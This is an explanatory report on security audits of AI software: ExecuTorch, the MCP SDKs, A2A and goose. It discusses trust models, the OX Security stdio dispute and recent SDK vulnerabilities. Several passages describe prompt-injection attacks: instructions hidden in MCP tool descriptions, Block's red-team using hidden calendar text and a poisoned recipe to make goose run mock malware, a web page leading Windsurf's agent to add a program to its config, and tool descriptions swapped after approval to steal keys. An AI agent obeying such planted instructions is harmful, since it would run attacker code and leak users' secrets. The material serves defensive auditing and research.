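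The ExecuTorch audit produced 42 findings: eight of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined. The most common mistake was unchecked arithmetic. Before reading a block of data, a program may add the block's starting position to its length and check that the sum lies within the file. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a sum that is too large can wrap around to a small one. If the numbers could only go up to 255, a start of 250 plus a length of 10 would come out as 4. The check would pass, and the program would then read or write outside the block it was supposed to use. ExecuTorch uses far larger numbers, but an attacker who writes the file can choose values large enough to have the same effect.

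Another high-severity finding was a reversed comparison, which accepted blocks of data that were too small. A third, found three years after the Safetensors audit, was in ExecuTorch's developer tools, which opened certain files with pickle and so could run code hidden in them.

Static analysis found few problems in ExecuTorch until the auditors wrote new rules for it. Semgrep found nothing with either its public rules or the auditing firm's private ones. In ExecuTorch's own code, Cppcheck found no security problems and CodeQL found one. After learning by other means what mistakes the developers tended to make, the auditors wrote five new Semgrep rules for those mistakes, and these rules found 26 more instances.

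Cygan and colleagues credit fuzzing with 23 of the 42 findings in ExecuTorch. The project already had some fuzz tests, and the auditors added a fairly simple one that fed malformed model files to the runtime. Fuzzing found only two of the eight high-severity flaws. The other six came from reading the code and from static analysis.

The auditors found so many high-severity issues in ExecuTorch in limited time that they were "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered." They advised developers not to use it to load models from untrusted sources until its checks had improved significantly.

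When the auditors checked again at the end of April, ExecuTorch's developers had fixed 37 of the 42 issues, partly fixed three and left two unfixed. One of the unfixed issues was an endless loop in XNNPACK, an outside library, which the developers decided was not theirs to fix. The other let a file cause unlimited memory use, and they had not agreed on a suitable limit. They had fully resolved all but one of the eight high-severity issues. The exception involved an old way of storing data in model files, which they turned off in the open-source version but still used internally. They also wrote a new validation layer meant to reject bad files before the rest of the runtime uses them.

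Trail of Bits had delivered its draft in February and completed the final report on 25 June. OSTIF's announcement gives the number of findings at each severity and describes the audit as limited in size and focus. It omits the two unresolved findings and the advice about untrusted models, so anyone deciding whether to use ExecuTorch needs to read the report itself.

The audit also supports the point about clean records, this time with a project whose record was not clean. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Executorch package* lists several vulnerabilities from 2025 in how ExecuTorch loads models, including integer overflows, the wraparound error described above. The published record was a good guide to the kind of flaw the auditors would find, but not to how many they would find.

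In 2025 the founder of OSTIF, posting as Derek_OSTIF, offered a free security review to vLLM, open-source software for serving language models to many users at once. He made the offer on the project's forum, in a thread titled *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. A maintainer gave a friendly reply but said vLLM most needed people to help fix issues. The founder said OSTIF could help with that too. It is not public whether a review followed.

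### MCP, A2A and goose

As of December 2026, a search found no commissioned, independent and published source-code audit of the MCP specification, any of the ten official MCP SDKs, the A2A SDKs, or goose, an open-source agent that the payments company Block contributed to the AAIF.

Anthropic, Google or Block may still have commissioned audits of them and kept the reports private, or an audit may be in progress. OSTIF had 25 unnamed engagements under way in January 2026, and publication can come months after the work is done, as it did with ExecuTorch and Kubernetes. But a private report is of little use to outside developers choosing an SDK, because they can't see what the reviewers examined or whether anyone fixed what they found.

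MCP's lack of an audit after two years is not unusual for open-source software. Kubernetes was five years old at its first audit, and curl was 18. Safetensors was audited sooner, within about a year of its release, but it is much smaller than MCP's collection of SDKs.

The organizations most likely to announce an audit have published other security work. The Agentic AI Foundation's blog, for instance, has guides to hardening MCP servers and to the revised authorization rules. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* presents the firm's research on attacks. In one attack, which the firm calls line jumping, a malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description. The model receives the description at the start, so the instructions can take effect before anyone calls the tool. The firm also offers a free program that sits between the application and a server and blocks changed descriptions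 until the user approves them. Trail of Bits does audit source code, but this work covers what a hostile server can do through the protocol and doesn't review an SDK's code.

The US National Security Agency issued an information sheet on MCP security on 20 May 2026, according to CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS*. The sheet warned about weak authentication, missing audit trails and injected instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI had published its own guide in January 2026. Both documents advise organizations on using MCP, but neither examines a particular version of an SDK. An academic analysis that compared ten MCP SDKs with the specification comes closer to an audit, but it was a research project and not a commissioned audit.

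The A2A SDKs have no published audit. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* describes them as "production-ready" in five languages, up from a single Python version.

The closest thing to a published audit of goose is a red-team exercise that Block ran itself. *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes how Block's security staff tried to break into employees' computers through the agent. They first sent calendar invitations with instructions hidden in invisible characters, hoping that someone would ask goose about the day's meetings. Google limited them to about 50 invitations a day, and after roughly five days none had worked.

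The team then turned to recipes, which are reusable goose workflows that people can share as links. A recipe could add hidden text to the system prompt, where it had more influence over the model than text in a calendar entry. Some employees ran a poisoned recipe during a fake training session, but a typo stopped the attack. The team then contacted goose's developers, pretending to report a bug with Arabic text, and one employee opened the recipe while investigating the report. The recipe got goose to download and run a program that imitated data-stealing malware. Block's defenders noticed and isolated the machine.

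The exercise led to changes in goose, which now displays a recipe's instructions before loading them and strips out invisible characters. According to Conffab's *Block red-teamed its own AI agent to run an infostealer* (2026), Block had published its account by mid-January 2026, when The Register covered it. The exercise was not independent, and it tested whether one attack chain would work against Block's staff and systems. The attackers needed only one weak point, so they had no reason to read the rest of the code.

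### Scans that call themselves audits

A search for "MCP audit" returns many results because vendors use the word loosely. LuciferForge's *Is your MCP server secure?* offers a "professional security audit" that scans a server once and returns a risk score from 0 to 100. *State of MCP Security Q1 2026* describes an automated scan of 19 servers under the heading "What We Audited". SoftwareSeni's *How the OX Security Audit Exposed 7000 Plus MCP Servers* applies the word to a security company's own research into one class of flaw.

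getcommit.dev's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found* describes a program that searched 19 repositories in April 2026 for 14 text patterns associated with vulnerabilities. The official Python SDK received the worst possible score, 100, with one finding rated critical. The vendor then checked all 862 findings from the scan by hand and concluded that most were false, which shows how little such a score can mean.

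That finding concerned two places where code starts another program through the operating system's shell, which is dangerous if an attacker can influence the command. In one, the SDK chose the program name from a fixed list of three. In the other, the command came from a developer using a tool on their own computer, so a malicious command would have been an attack only on themselves. Neither place was in the part of the SDK that servers import.

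Eight of the 19 repositories scored 100, and none of them turned out to have a critical flaw in the code that users run. The most serious flaw the vendor confirmed was in a server that scored 73, and it let an attacker add commands to a database query. Several servers scored 0, including GitHub's official one, but getcommit.dev acknowledges that its patterns suit Python and JavaScript better than Go, which the GitHub server is written in.

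Better tools err in the opposite direction, by missing problems. Semgrep's existing rules found nothing in ExecuTorch, where Trail of Bits recorded 42 problems. A vendor who ran only those rules and called the result an audit would have reported no problems.

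## Setting the scope: whom the software trusts

getcommit.dev dismissed part of its critical finding in the official Python SDK because only a developer could supply the dangerous command, on their own computer. This reasoning relied on a trust model, a statement of which parties a piece of software assumes to be honest and which it must defend against. Auditors need one before they start reading code, because it determines which behavior counts as a flaw.

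Auditors draw up a trust model by listing everyone and everything that can affect the software, and what each of them controls. They then mark the boundaries, where something from a less trusted party reaches a more privileged one and the code has to check it. For example, a web address supplied by a stranger's server crosses a boundary if the client fetches it from inside a company network. There is no boundary if the sender could already do everything the receiver can.

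### The parties in MCP

| Party | What it controls | How far the others can trust it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Which servers to add and which actions to approve | Honest, but may approve something harmful by mistake |
| Application (host) | Permissions, the conversation, and the commands that start local servers | The user has to trust it completely |
| Client | The connection to one server | Part of the application, but a stranger to a remote server |
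| SDK | Message parsing, transport and much of the login code | Both ends rely on it |
| Local server | Whatever the user's account can reach, unless something confines it | Trusted from the moment it starts |
| Remote server | Its tool descriptions, its results, and the addresses it gives to clients | Possibly hostile |
| Login service | Who receives access rights | Usually honest, but a client may also deal with a hostile one |
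| Model | Which tools to request, and with what arguments | Any text it reads may manipulate it |

A local server gets so much trust because someone has chosen to run it on the machine. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, it has the same privileges as the client, so a malicious server can read the user's files without exploiting a bug in the SDK.

A remote server has no such access, and the client's code must prevent it from gaining any. *Trust Boundaries*, a guide to the March 2025 version of MCP, describes the link between client and server as often the least trusted of all. During login, for example, the server gives the client web addresses to contact. A malicious server can supply an address inside the client's own network, such as the one where cloud machines collect their credentials, and the client may fetch it. The official guidance therefore recommends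 that clients block private addresses.

The July 2026 revision defends against hostile login services by checking which service issued a code. The guidance acknowledges that this works only if the honest service identifies itself in its replies.

The model is the hardest party to classify as trusted or untrusted. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, describes two assumptions in a typical MCP installation. The host trusts the server to limit what its tools do, and the server trusts that the arguments it receives come from an authorized host that has vetted them. But the arguments come from a model, and an attacker can influence them by planting text where the model will read it. A server therefore has to treat arguments as untrusted even when the client has logged in correctly.

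Trust boundaries can also move between versions. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July revision shifted security enforcement from the protocol to developers. For example, the protocol no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember a shopping cart issues its own identifier for the cart and gets it back as a tool argument. The server has to check that the cart belongs to the caller. An audit of the SDK would not reveal a missing check, because the check belongs in the server's own code.

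### The OX Security disclosure

The main public dispute about MCP's trust model concerns how the SDKs start local servers. With stdio, the application gives the SDK a command (a program's name and its arguments), and the SDK has the operating system run it. Normally a developer has written the command into the source code, or a user has saved it in a configuration file. The SDK does not check that the program is an MCP server before running it. If it isn't, the SDK reports an error only after the program has run.

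On 15 April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described this as a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. The security company's complaint was that many products let outsiders influence the command. Its technical account, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, describes several cases:

- Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only network transports on its settings page. The system behind the page accepted stdio as well, so a logged-in user could run commands on Letta's production machines.
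- LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let anyone who could reach its settings page add a local server, without logging in. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet, although its developers had designed it for local use.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its AI agent edit the file that lists local servers. A malicious website could get the agent to add an entry, which Windsurf then ran without asking the user.

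OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", but by its own account the victim first visits the attacker's site and copies a prompt from it.

OX says it ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 private disclosures. It lists 10 CVE entries, nine rated critical and one high, though one identifier appears twice, for different products. At publication, vendors had patched three of the 10. None of the entries is for an official SDK. However, *MCP Security*, in the documentation for the programming library llmist, describes CVE-2026-30623 as a flaw in four official SDKs, while OX assigns it to LiteLLM, a product that connects programs to many different models.

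OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. The fullest version of Anthropic's reply comes from OX's longer report, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Anthropic called the behavior an explicit part of how stdio servers work and wrote, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." *Ox Security Report*, written by someone who built a security gateway for this kind of problem, is scathing about the answer. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* found only one word from Anthropic on the record, "expected". As of 1 May, Anthropic had not published a statement or answered VentureBeat's request for comment, so its position is known mainly from its critics' accounts.

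Nine days after OX's first message, Anthropic added a warning to its security policy that developers should use stdio adapters with caution. OX's researchers said the change "didn't fix anything". LangChain and FastMCP, two frameworks that build on the SDK, gave OX much the same answer as Anthropic. LangChain wrote that an application's author is responsible for checking input from untrusted sources.

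### 150 million downloads and 200,000 servers

The figure of 150 million downloads appears to combine three Python packages. According to flyingpenguin, the official Python SDK has 73 million, LiteLLM 57 million and FastMCP 22 million, for a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation could count twice. The total still understates how widely people use MCP, since it leaves out the nine other official SDKs. But it does not show how many of the programs start local servers, or how many of those accept the command from a stranger.

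The figure of 200,000 servers is mostly an extrapolation. OX found 7,374 public servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and estimated the total from there. VentureBeat mentions a ratio but does not give it. The estimate is about 27 times the count. OX wrote "up to 200,000", but VentureBeat dropped "up to" from its headline.

Even the 7,374 figure is hard to interpret. A stdio server doesn't listen on the network, so an internet scan can't find one directly. The scan can find applications that can start stdio servers, but whether an outsider can choose the command depends on each application's login and settings. The attacks on six live platforms are much better evidence, because OX ran commands there.

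Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet on 28 April, four days after the company began looking, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. These counts cover services that answer MCP requests over the network, so they don't measure how many applications can start a local program.

### Who should check the command?

OX wants the protection in the SDK, where one change could help every program built on it. Otherwise, thousands of developers must each recognize the danger themselves, and nothing in the SDK alerts them to it. Some developers who did recognize it still failed to prevent it. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters from them, but OX got around the filter in one step by using a permitted program to start another.

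Carter Rees, an AI executive whom VentureBeat interviewed, thinks so many separate failures are evidence against the design. If one product passes untrusted input to a dangerous function, its developers made a mistake, but if many unrelated products do, the function probably makes that mistake easy. "Guidance is not an architectural control," Rees said. American security agencies seem to share some of this concern. Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in* reports that their guidance from May and June 2026 listed the stdio transport as a structural risk.

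The argument for Anthropic's position is that the function exists to start a program the caller has chosen, so starting that program is hardly a bug. On this view, someone who can edit the configuration on a machine can already run programs there, and if an application gives that power to strangers, the flaw is in the application. ARMO, a security vendor, accepts that OX's research is real but points out that many other developer tools also turn configuration into running code.

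It is also technically difficult to distinguish a developer's command from an attacker's, because the SDK receives the command as text that looks the same whoever wrote it. Database libraries reduced a similar problem, SQL injection, by letting developers send the fixed query separately from the user's input, but that doesn't work when the input is itself the command.

OX proposed four remedies:

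1. Applications could start only servers described in a manifest, a list prepared in advance.
2. The SDK could block risky programs by default.
3. Developers could have to set a flag marked as dangerous before using commands that vary.
4. Marketplaces could require signed security information from verified developers.

The fourth is a response to another OX test, in which nine of 11 MCP registries accepted a harmless imitation of a malicious server. Anthropic declined all four, according to flyingpenguin.

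The Flowise case is OX's best evidence that developers can't be left to filter commands, but it also counts against the second remedy. An allowlist in the SDK would have the same weakness if it included programs that can run other programs, and a useful list has to include some. The llmist library already has an allowlist of eight programs, including Python and Node. It also refuses commands with suspicious characters, and developers can override the list with an explicit setting. This probably prevents some accidents, but many MCP servers are Python scripts, and an attacker who can choose which script Python runs doesn't need any other program.

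The SDK can't detect whether a command is fixed or varies, so it would have to require the flag from every developer or rely on developers to know when they need it. OX's sample code sets the flag on a call with a fixed, harmless command. If every tutorial did the same, developers would soon copy the line without thinking.

A manifest would be stronger, because an outsider could choose only among commands that someone had already approved. It would probably have stopped the attack on Letta AI. It would do less for products that let users add new local servers, since these would have to let users add to the manifest too. Those products need a login, clear consent and a sandbox to limit what a program can reach on the machine.

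On this evidence, Anthropic is right that the function works as designed, but the design does take people by surprise, as OX argues. A safer default in the SDK would be worthwhile, but OX overstates its effect by claiming that one change would "instantly" protect every project. Each project would still have to install the new SDK, and some would turn the protection off.

### The written rule on stdio

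MCP's maintainers have since published a policy that sets out part of their trust model. Under this policy, an SDK does not defend a client or server against a malicious counterpart on the other end of a stdio connection. The maintainers reason that a malicious server can already run code, because the client started it, and that a malicious client already controls the server process. If a bug only lets one side crash or hang the other, or exhaust its resources, they treat it as an ordinary defect and not as a vulnerability.

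Two kinds of stdio bug remain in scope. The first is a bug in code that an attacker can also reach through a remote transport. Suppose a malformed message makes the SDK's parser hang. A report of the hang is out of scope if only stdio uses that parser, but in scope if the HTTP transport uses it too, because a stranger can then send the same message over the internet. An auditor therefore has to trace which parts of the stdio code the network code shares.

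The other is a bug that leads to a sandbox escape. If a client runs a server in a container with few privileges, and an SDK bug lets the server run code outside the container, the maintainers want it reported privately. But according to the policy, "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox," and whoever deploys the server is responsible for building and maintaining that container.

The rule on malicious counterparts concerns a hostile client or server, so it does not quite cover OX's attacks. OX's attacker starts as a website visitor, or someone who wrote some text, and gets words into the command before the SDK receives it. Anthropic's reply to OX also assumes that whoever supplies the command has permission to run it.

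Under the official guidance, the application is responsible for checking this. An application that lets users add a local server with one click must show the exact command in full, identify it as dangerous and wait for approval. It should also run the server in a sandbox. But these rules apply to one-click setup and don't clearly cover an agent that edits a configuration file, as in Windsurf. An auditor who found that gap could report it as a flaw in the guidance, even if every SDK followed the guidance.

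Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for its example servers describes them as educational and not ready for production, and does not accept vulnerability reports about them. Developers copy example code, so an audit that also excludes these servers may miss mistakes that end up in real products.

### One function, two results

Suppose two auditors read the function that starts a local server. One assumes that whoever supplies the command is allowed to run programs on the machine, and records nothing. The other assumes that the command could come from a stranger, who could then take over the machine, and records a critical finding. They agree about what the code does, but a reader who compares only the number of critical findings would think they had audited different software.

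The security firm Cantina's *MCP STDIO code execution risk* places the trust boundary at the point where a product fills in the command. If a model, a user's request or a writable configuration file can affect that command, the product has passed untrusted input to code that starts programs. It can therefore be consistent to issue CVEs for the products and have no finding for the SDK. This leaves open whether the SDK's maintainers should have expected products to make this mistake.

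It is better to review the code against the project's stated trust model and then test the model's assumptions separately. An assumption such as "applications do not pass untrusted input to this function" is a factual claim and can be wrong, so an auditor who simply adopts the model lets the maintainers exclude real problems by definition. An auditor who ignores the model will report a lot of intended behavior, and the maintainers will reasonably reject most of those reports.

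OX has shown that the claim is sometimes wrong, but not how often, because its researchers were looking for vulnerable products rather than measuring a failure rate. An auditor could take a random sample of, say, 50 programs that use the function and count how many let an outsider influence the command. If only one did, better documentation would probably be enough. If 15 did, the maintainers would have a strong reason to change the function, whatever their policy says about responsibility. Checking 50 programs for this pattern would take some days, which is a lot in an audit of a few weeks, but the result would apply to all ten SDKs because they all start local servers the same way.

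The audit report should then list the function as a design risk, separate from the coding errors, and state the condition that makes it dangerous. A single severity rating would mislead some readers, because the risk is nil for a program with a fixed command and critical for a public website that accepts commands from visitors. Trail of Bits stated such a condition for the curl error, which an attacker could exploit only by controlling the command-line options, so readers could judge whether the high rating applied to them.

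### Prompt injection through tool text

Prompt injection is harder to scope because no function contains the flaw. An SDK that delivers a malicious tool description to the application word for word is working correctly. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, put attackers who plant such text first among their three types of MCP adversary, so an audit that ignored them would leave out a central threat. But if auditors reported every place where text reaches a model, their findings would cover the whole protocol.

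Some vendors exclude the model's own weaknesses from scope but include attacks that reach the model. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server for Vault, a product that stores passwords and keys. It leaves out weaknesses of the underlying model but lists attacks in which a malicious server overrides another server's tools or changes its own tools after the user has approved them. The Coalition for Secure AI makes a similar distinction in its twelve categories of threat, which include separate categories for failure to validate input, failure to separate input from instructions, and badly designed privileges.

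The most practical assumption for an audit is that an attacker controls the model's output as soon as the model has read untrusted text. Auditors then don't need to test whether a particular sentence can manipulate a particular model, a result that may change with the next model. They can examine what the surrounding code would let an attacker do through the model. Under this assumption, the Windsurf case is an ordinary finding because the model could write to a file that starts programs, and nobody had to approve the change.

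The same approach works for attacks that involve several tools. Penligent, a security vendor, describes how a reply from a weather server could lead a model to use a second tool that reads private files. The weather server needs no access to the files, because the application has given the model access to both tools. An auditor of the application should check whether it asks the user before a sensitive action and shows the actual arguments. An auditor of the SDK should check that it reliably links each tool to the server it came from, since the application needs that link to apply different rules to different servers.

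The SDK and the application share responsibility for handling changes to a tool's description after the user has approved it. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes a server that first presents a harmless description, then replaces it with one containing instructions for the model to steal a private key. The client loads the new text without asking the user to approve it again. Schneider cites 2025 research from Elastic Security Labs, which found that most MCP clients did not ask again. An SDK could help by making the change visible to the application, but only the application can show it to the user and wait for an answer.

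MCP has no settled rule yet for tools that change. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's Security Interest Group is still discussing whether a changed tool should count as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event. The group is also working on a shared threat model and on how to isolate stdio servers. Until the group decides how to treat changed tools, auditors and maintainers have to agree in the scope document on how to treat a changed description, or they are likely to argue about it after the auditors report one as a flaw.

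## Reviewing the code of a protocol SDK

After agreeing on the scope, auditors usually map where outside data enters the SDK, read the most sensitive parts of the code by hand, run static analysis, fuzz the parsers, and check the dependencies and the release process. They then confirm and rate each suspected flaw. The order isn't strict, because auditors often go back to another step when they discover something new.

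On 20 October 2026 the MCP project published five advisories for its TypeScript SDK. The flaws differ enough to show what each step of a review can do. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them with the affected versions. The SDK has an older 1.x line in a single package and a newer 2.x line with separate packages for clients and servers.

| Flaw | Rating | Affected versions | Is upgrading enough? |
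| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies delivered to the wrong client (CVE-2026-111770) | High | 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 (server) | No |
| Login tokens meant for another service accepted (CVE-2026-111771) | Medium | 1.6.0 to 1.31.0, 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 (server) | No |
| Memory exhausted by one request (CVE-2026-111768) | High | 1.3.0 to 1.31.0, 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 (server) | No |
| Private headers sent on after a redirect (CVE-2026-111769) | Medium | Up to 1.31.0, 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 (client) | Yes |
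| Tasks not tied to a session (CVE-2026-111767) | High | 1.24.0 to 1.31.0, if the server uses the experimental task store | Yes |

The fixes are in versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0. None of the five flaws affects a server that only uses stdio.

### Mapping where outside data enters

Reviewers first list every place where data from a less trusted party reaches the SDK. On a server, this data includes the headers and body of each web request, with its login token, session identifier and tool arguments. On a client, it includes replies, redirects, tool descriptions and the login details that a server supplies. Reviewers then note which checks the code applies to each entry. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance provides a baseline for what those checks should be.

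Such a list would probably have exposed a gap in the Python SDK. Its two main HTTP transports used a check of the Host and Origin headers that protects against DNS rebinding. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026), a third transport lacked this check, and developers had no setting to turn it on. That transport used WebSockets, connections that stay open so that either side can send at any time. releasealert.dev's *CVE History* gives the flaw a score of 8.1 and lists version 1.28.1 as the fix. The project had already deprecated the WebSocket transport, and reviewers can easily skip deprecated code even though users still run it.

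Unsafe defaults are also worth looking for at this stage. Before version 1.23.0, the Python SDK's DNS rebinding protection for HTTP servers was off unless the developer configured it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) records the same default in the TypeScript SDK, and the Go SDK had it too.

Some outside data is dangerous even though it looks harmless. An MCP server can publish an output schema that describes the form of a tool's results, and that schema can refer to another schema at a web address. The Python client checked results with a library that opened any such address by default, so a server could make the client request a page from inside the client's own network or read a local file. The library was working as designed, so a scan for known vulnerabilities in dependencies would not have found this problem. A reviewer who had listed the schema as data chosen by the server would have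 had a reason to check how the library handled it.

Mapping is good at finding forgotten entry points and missing checks. It doesn't show whether the existing checks work, and it is poor at finding flaws that arise only when two individually harmless messages interact.

### Replies to the wrong client

The most serious October flaw is of that kind and involves the numbers that match replies to requests. Clients built with the SDK count from 0, so two clients will normally both send a request 0, a request 1 and so on. This causes no trouble if the server keeps the clients' requests separate. But if the developer creates a single server or transport object for all clients, the SDK may keep one shared record of where each numbered reply should go.

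Suppose client A asks for its customer's invoices, which takes three seconds, and client B asks for the weather one second after A.

| Time | Event | Destination on record for reply 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | A sends request 0, for invoices | A |
| 1 second | B sends request 0, for the weather | B |
| 3 seconds | The invoices are ready | B |

The SDK looks up number 0, finds B's connection, and sends the invoices there. B's client is waiting for a reply numbered 0, so it accepts them. A's client keeps waiting. Both clients may have logged in correctly, and neither has sent anything unusual.

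This explanation follows the February 2026 advisory for the same flaw in the 1.x line, which Endor Labs reproduces in *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse*. The advisory also describes a related flaw in which clients have separate transports but share the server object. The object stores only the transport that connected last, so a progress update meant for client A can go to client B.

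The maintainers fixed the 1.x line in version 1.26.0 by making the SDK refuse to share these objects. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) dates the advisory to 4 February. Versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 had the flaw again, and the October fix works in much the same way as the one in 1.26.0. A reviewer who tested the 2.x code for the February flaw would probably have found it quickly, so a project's old advisories are worth reading before its new code. Old bug reports can help too. The February advisory links to issues 204 and 243 in the project's public tracker, which are early reports given that the October fix is number 2,918.

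The other steps of a review would have had trouble finding this flaw. Static analysis tools have no general rule about which client should receive a reply. Tests pass with one client, and also with two if their requests don't overlap. A reviewer reading the code can ask what happens to the record when a second client uses the same number, but has to know that developers share server objects in practice.

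### Example code

Until the fix, the official README examples for the packages that connect the SDK to common ways of running a JavaScript web server (Express, Fastify, Hono and Node) created a server and transport once at startup and shared them. Cornelißen warns that anyone who followed these examples has probably copied the flaw. An earlier wording of the February advisory, preserved in Docker's *CVE-2026-25536*, called sharing "the natural but incorrect pattern". The maintainers corrected the examples in the same change that fixed the code.

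Documentation therefore belongs in the review. Auditors can run each example as written, connect two clients at once, and check the replies. This takes much less time than reading the transport code. The project's security policy excludes its example servers. An auditor who also excluded README files would have missed the most likely source of vulnerable programs.

Reviewers should also read the upgrade instructions. One of the advisory's three remedies for the wrong-client flaw is a new function, createMcpHandler, which builds a fresh server for every call. The official Model Context Protocol upgrade guide warns that this function checks neither the Host nor the Origin header. Developers who relied on the older transport's protection against DNS rebinding have to add those checks in front of the new function. A developer who read only the advisory might fix the leak but lose that protection.

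### Sessions and tasks

The July 2026 revision of the specification dropped sessions, but the SDKs still support clients that use them. Reviewers check who can use each session and when it ends, and the Python SDK had flaws in both areas.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) describes a flaw that let a user send messages in another user's session after learning its identifier. The SDK matched each incoming message to a session by the identifier alone, without checking that the sender had created the session. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a teaching page, includes this mistake among the typical flaws of MCP servers.

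GitLab reports another flaw: in affected versions, sessions never expired. A session's entry stayed in memory even after the client closed it, and the server did not limit the number of sessions, so a client could make its memory use grow indefinitely. A short test would not reveal this, because each session uses little memory. A reviewer can find it by following a session through the code from creation to deletion.

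The October task flaw is another failure to check ownership. A task is a long-running job whose result the client can fetch later using an identifier. The TypeScript SDK's experimental task store did not restrict tasks to the session that created them. The Python SDK had the same problem, which let any connected client list other clients' tasks, read their results or cancel them, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-52870*.

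The Python fix was in version 1.27.2, available by 16 July. The TypeScript fix came out on 2 October, at least 11 weeks later. Anyone auditing one MCP SDK should therefore check it for the flaws published in the others, which takes much less time than finding each flaw independently.

### Logins and redirects

MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user with a token instead of the user's password. A company's login service may issue tokens for many internal services, and each token normally includes an audience, which identifies the service it is for. The TypeScript SDK did not check that a token's audience matched the server receiving it. An MCP server for the payroll system might accept a valid token issued for the cafeteria's ordering system. Ordinary tests miss this because they use correct tokens and obviously invalid ones, but rarely valid tokens for a different service.

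This mistake also occurs outside MCP. OpenFGA, an open-source authorization program, skipped the audience check if its operator had not configured an audience, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55689* (2026). Kodem's *mcp vulnerabilities* lists the flaw in the MCP Python SDK too and rates it medium, the same as in the TypeScript SDK.

The redirect flaw affected clients. A web server can answer a request by redirecting the client to another address. The TypeScript client followed redirects to any domain and sent its custom headers along, including any that contained a secret key. On a 307 or 308 redirect, the client also resends the request body, which during a login can contain its long-lived secret. The fixed client follows a redirect only if it stays on the same site, though it allows a switch from HTTP to HTTPS.

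The Python SDK had this flaw too, and its login code followed redirects separately from its main transports. A reviewer who stopped after finding the flaw in the transports would have left the login code exposed. Auditors therefore search the rest of the code for the same mistake after each finding.

The security firm Cycode reported another login flaw in the Python SDK that shows why reviewers have to trace credentials to their destination. To log in, a client asks the MCP server which login service to use. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) explains that affected versions did not always check the server's answer. A malicious server could supply login details that showed the user a genuine login page but sent the client's credentials to the attacker.

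The client sent the attacker its secret, the one-time code from the login, and a proof key. The proof key is supposed to make a stolen code useless, but it can't if the attacker has the key too. The user would have seen nothing wrong, and two of the SDK's login methods are meant for unattended programs and need no user. The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1.

A functional test would have missed this as well, since logging in to an honest server worked. Automated tools might warn about a request to an address chosen by an outsider, but an MCP client makes such requests all the time. To recognize the flaw, a reviewer has to know that the credentials belong to one login service and that the code never checks whether it is sending them there.

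### Static analysis

Static analysis is better at finding code that is dangerous in itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) describes an address-matching pattern in the TypeScript SDK that contained one repetition inside another. When the pattern fails to match, the program may try every way of dividing the text between the two repetitions. With 30 places where it has two choices, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, which take 11 seconds to try at 100 million attempts a second. With 40 such places it takes about three hours, and the server is stuck the whole time. Many analyzers have a rule for nested repetitions, which works without any information specific to MCP.

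The tools are weak at finding missing code, because a general-purpose tool can't flag an absent check or limit unless someone has specified where it belongs. Four of the five October flaws involve a missing check or limit on the audience of a token, the destination of a redirect, the owner of a task, or the number of elements in a request.

Auditors can write their own rules to search the code, as Trail of Bits did for ExecuTorch. For an MCP SDK, one rule could list every web request that follows redirects automatically, and another could list every place where the code finds a session or task by its identifier alone. Many of the results would be harmless, but a person could check a few dozen in a day, and the maintainers could run the rules on every later change.

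### Fuzzing

In the languages of the MCP SDKs, fuzzing mostly finds crashes, hangs and excessive memory use. It is well suited to finding bugs like one in the Python SDK before version 1.9.4, where a malformed request could make a server unavailable until someone restarted it.

Several SDKs also read data without a limit on its size:

- The Ruby server read a request's entire body into memory before processing it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-67432*.
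- The PHP client had a similar problem with data from an untrusted server, as OSV's *CVE-2026-53965* describes.
- The Kotlin SDK stored everything it received over stdio until a line ended, however long the line was, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53937* (2026).

The TypeScript SDK limited the size of each request, to 4 MiB by default, but not the number of elements in it. A small message can contain a great many tiny elements, and the SDK needed memory to check each one. A single request within the size limit could therefore crash the server, and the sender did not need to log in. Tools that accept a list or a free-form set of named values were the most exposed.

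To find this flaw with a fuzzer, the auditors would have needed to include large messages, run them against a tool that accepts lists, and set a memory limit so that excessive use counted as a failure. Fuzzers often favor short inputs because they can try more of them, but a short input would not have used enough memory to expose the flaw.

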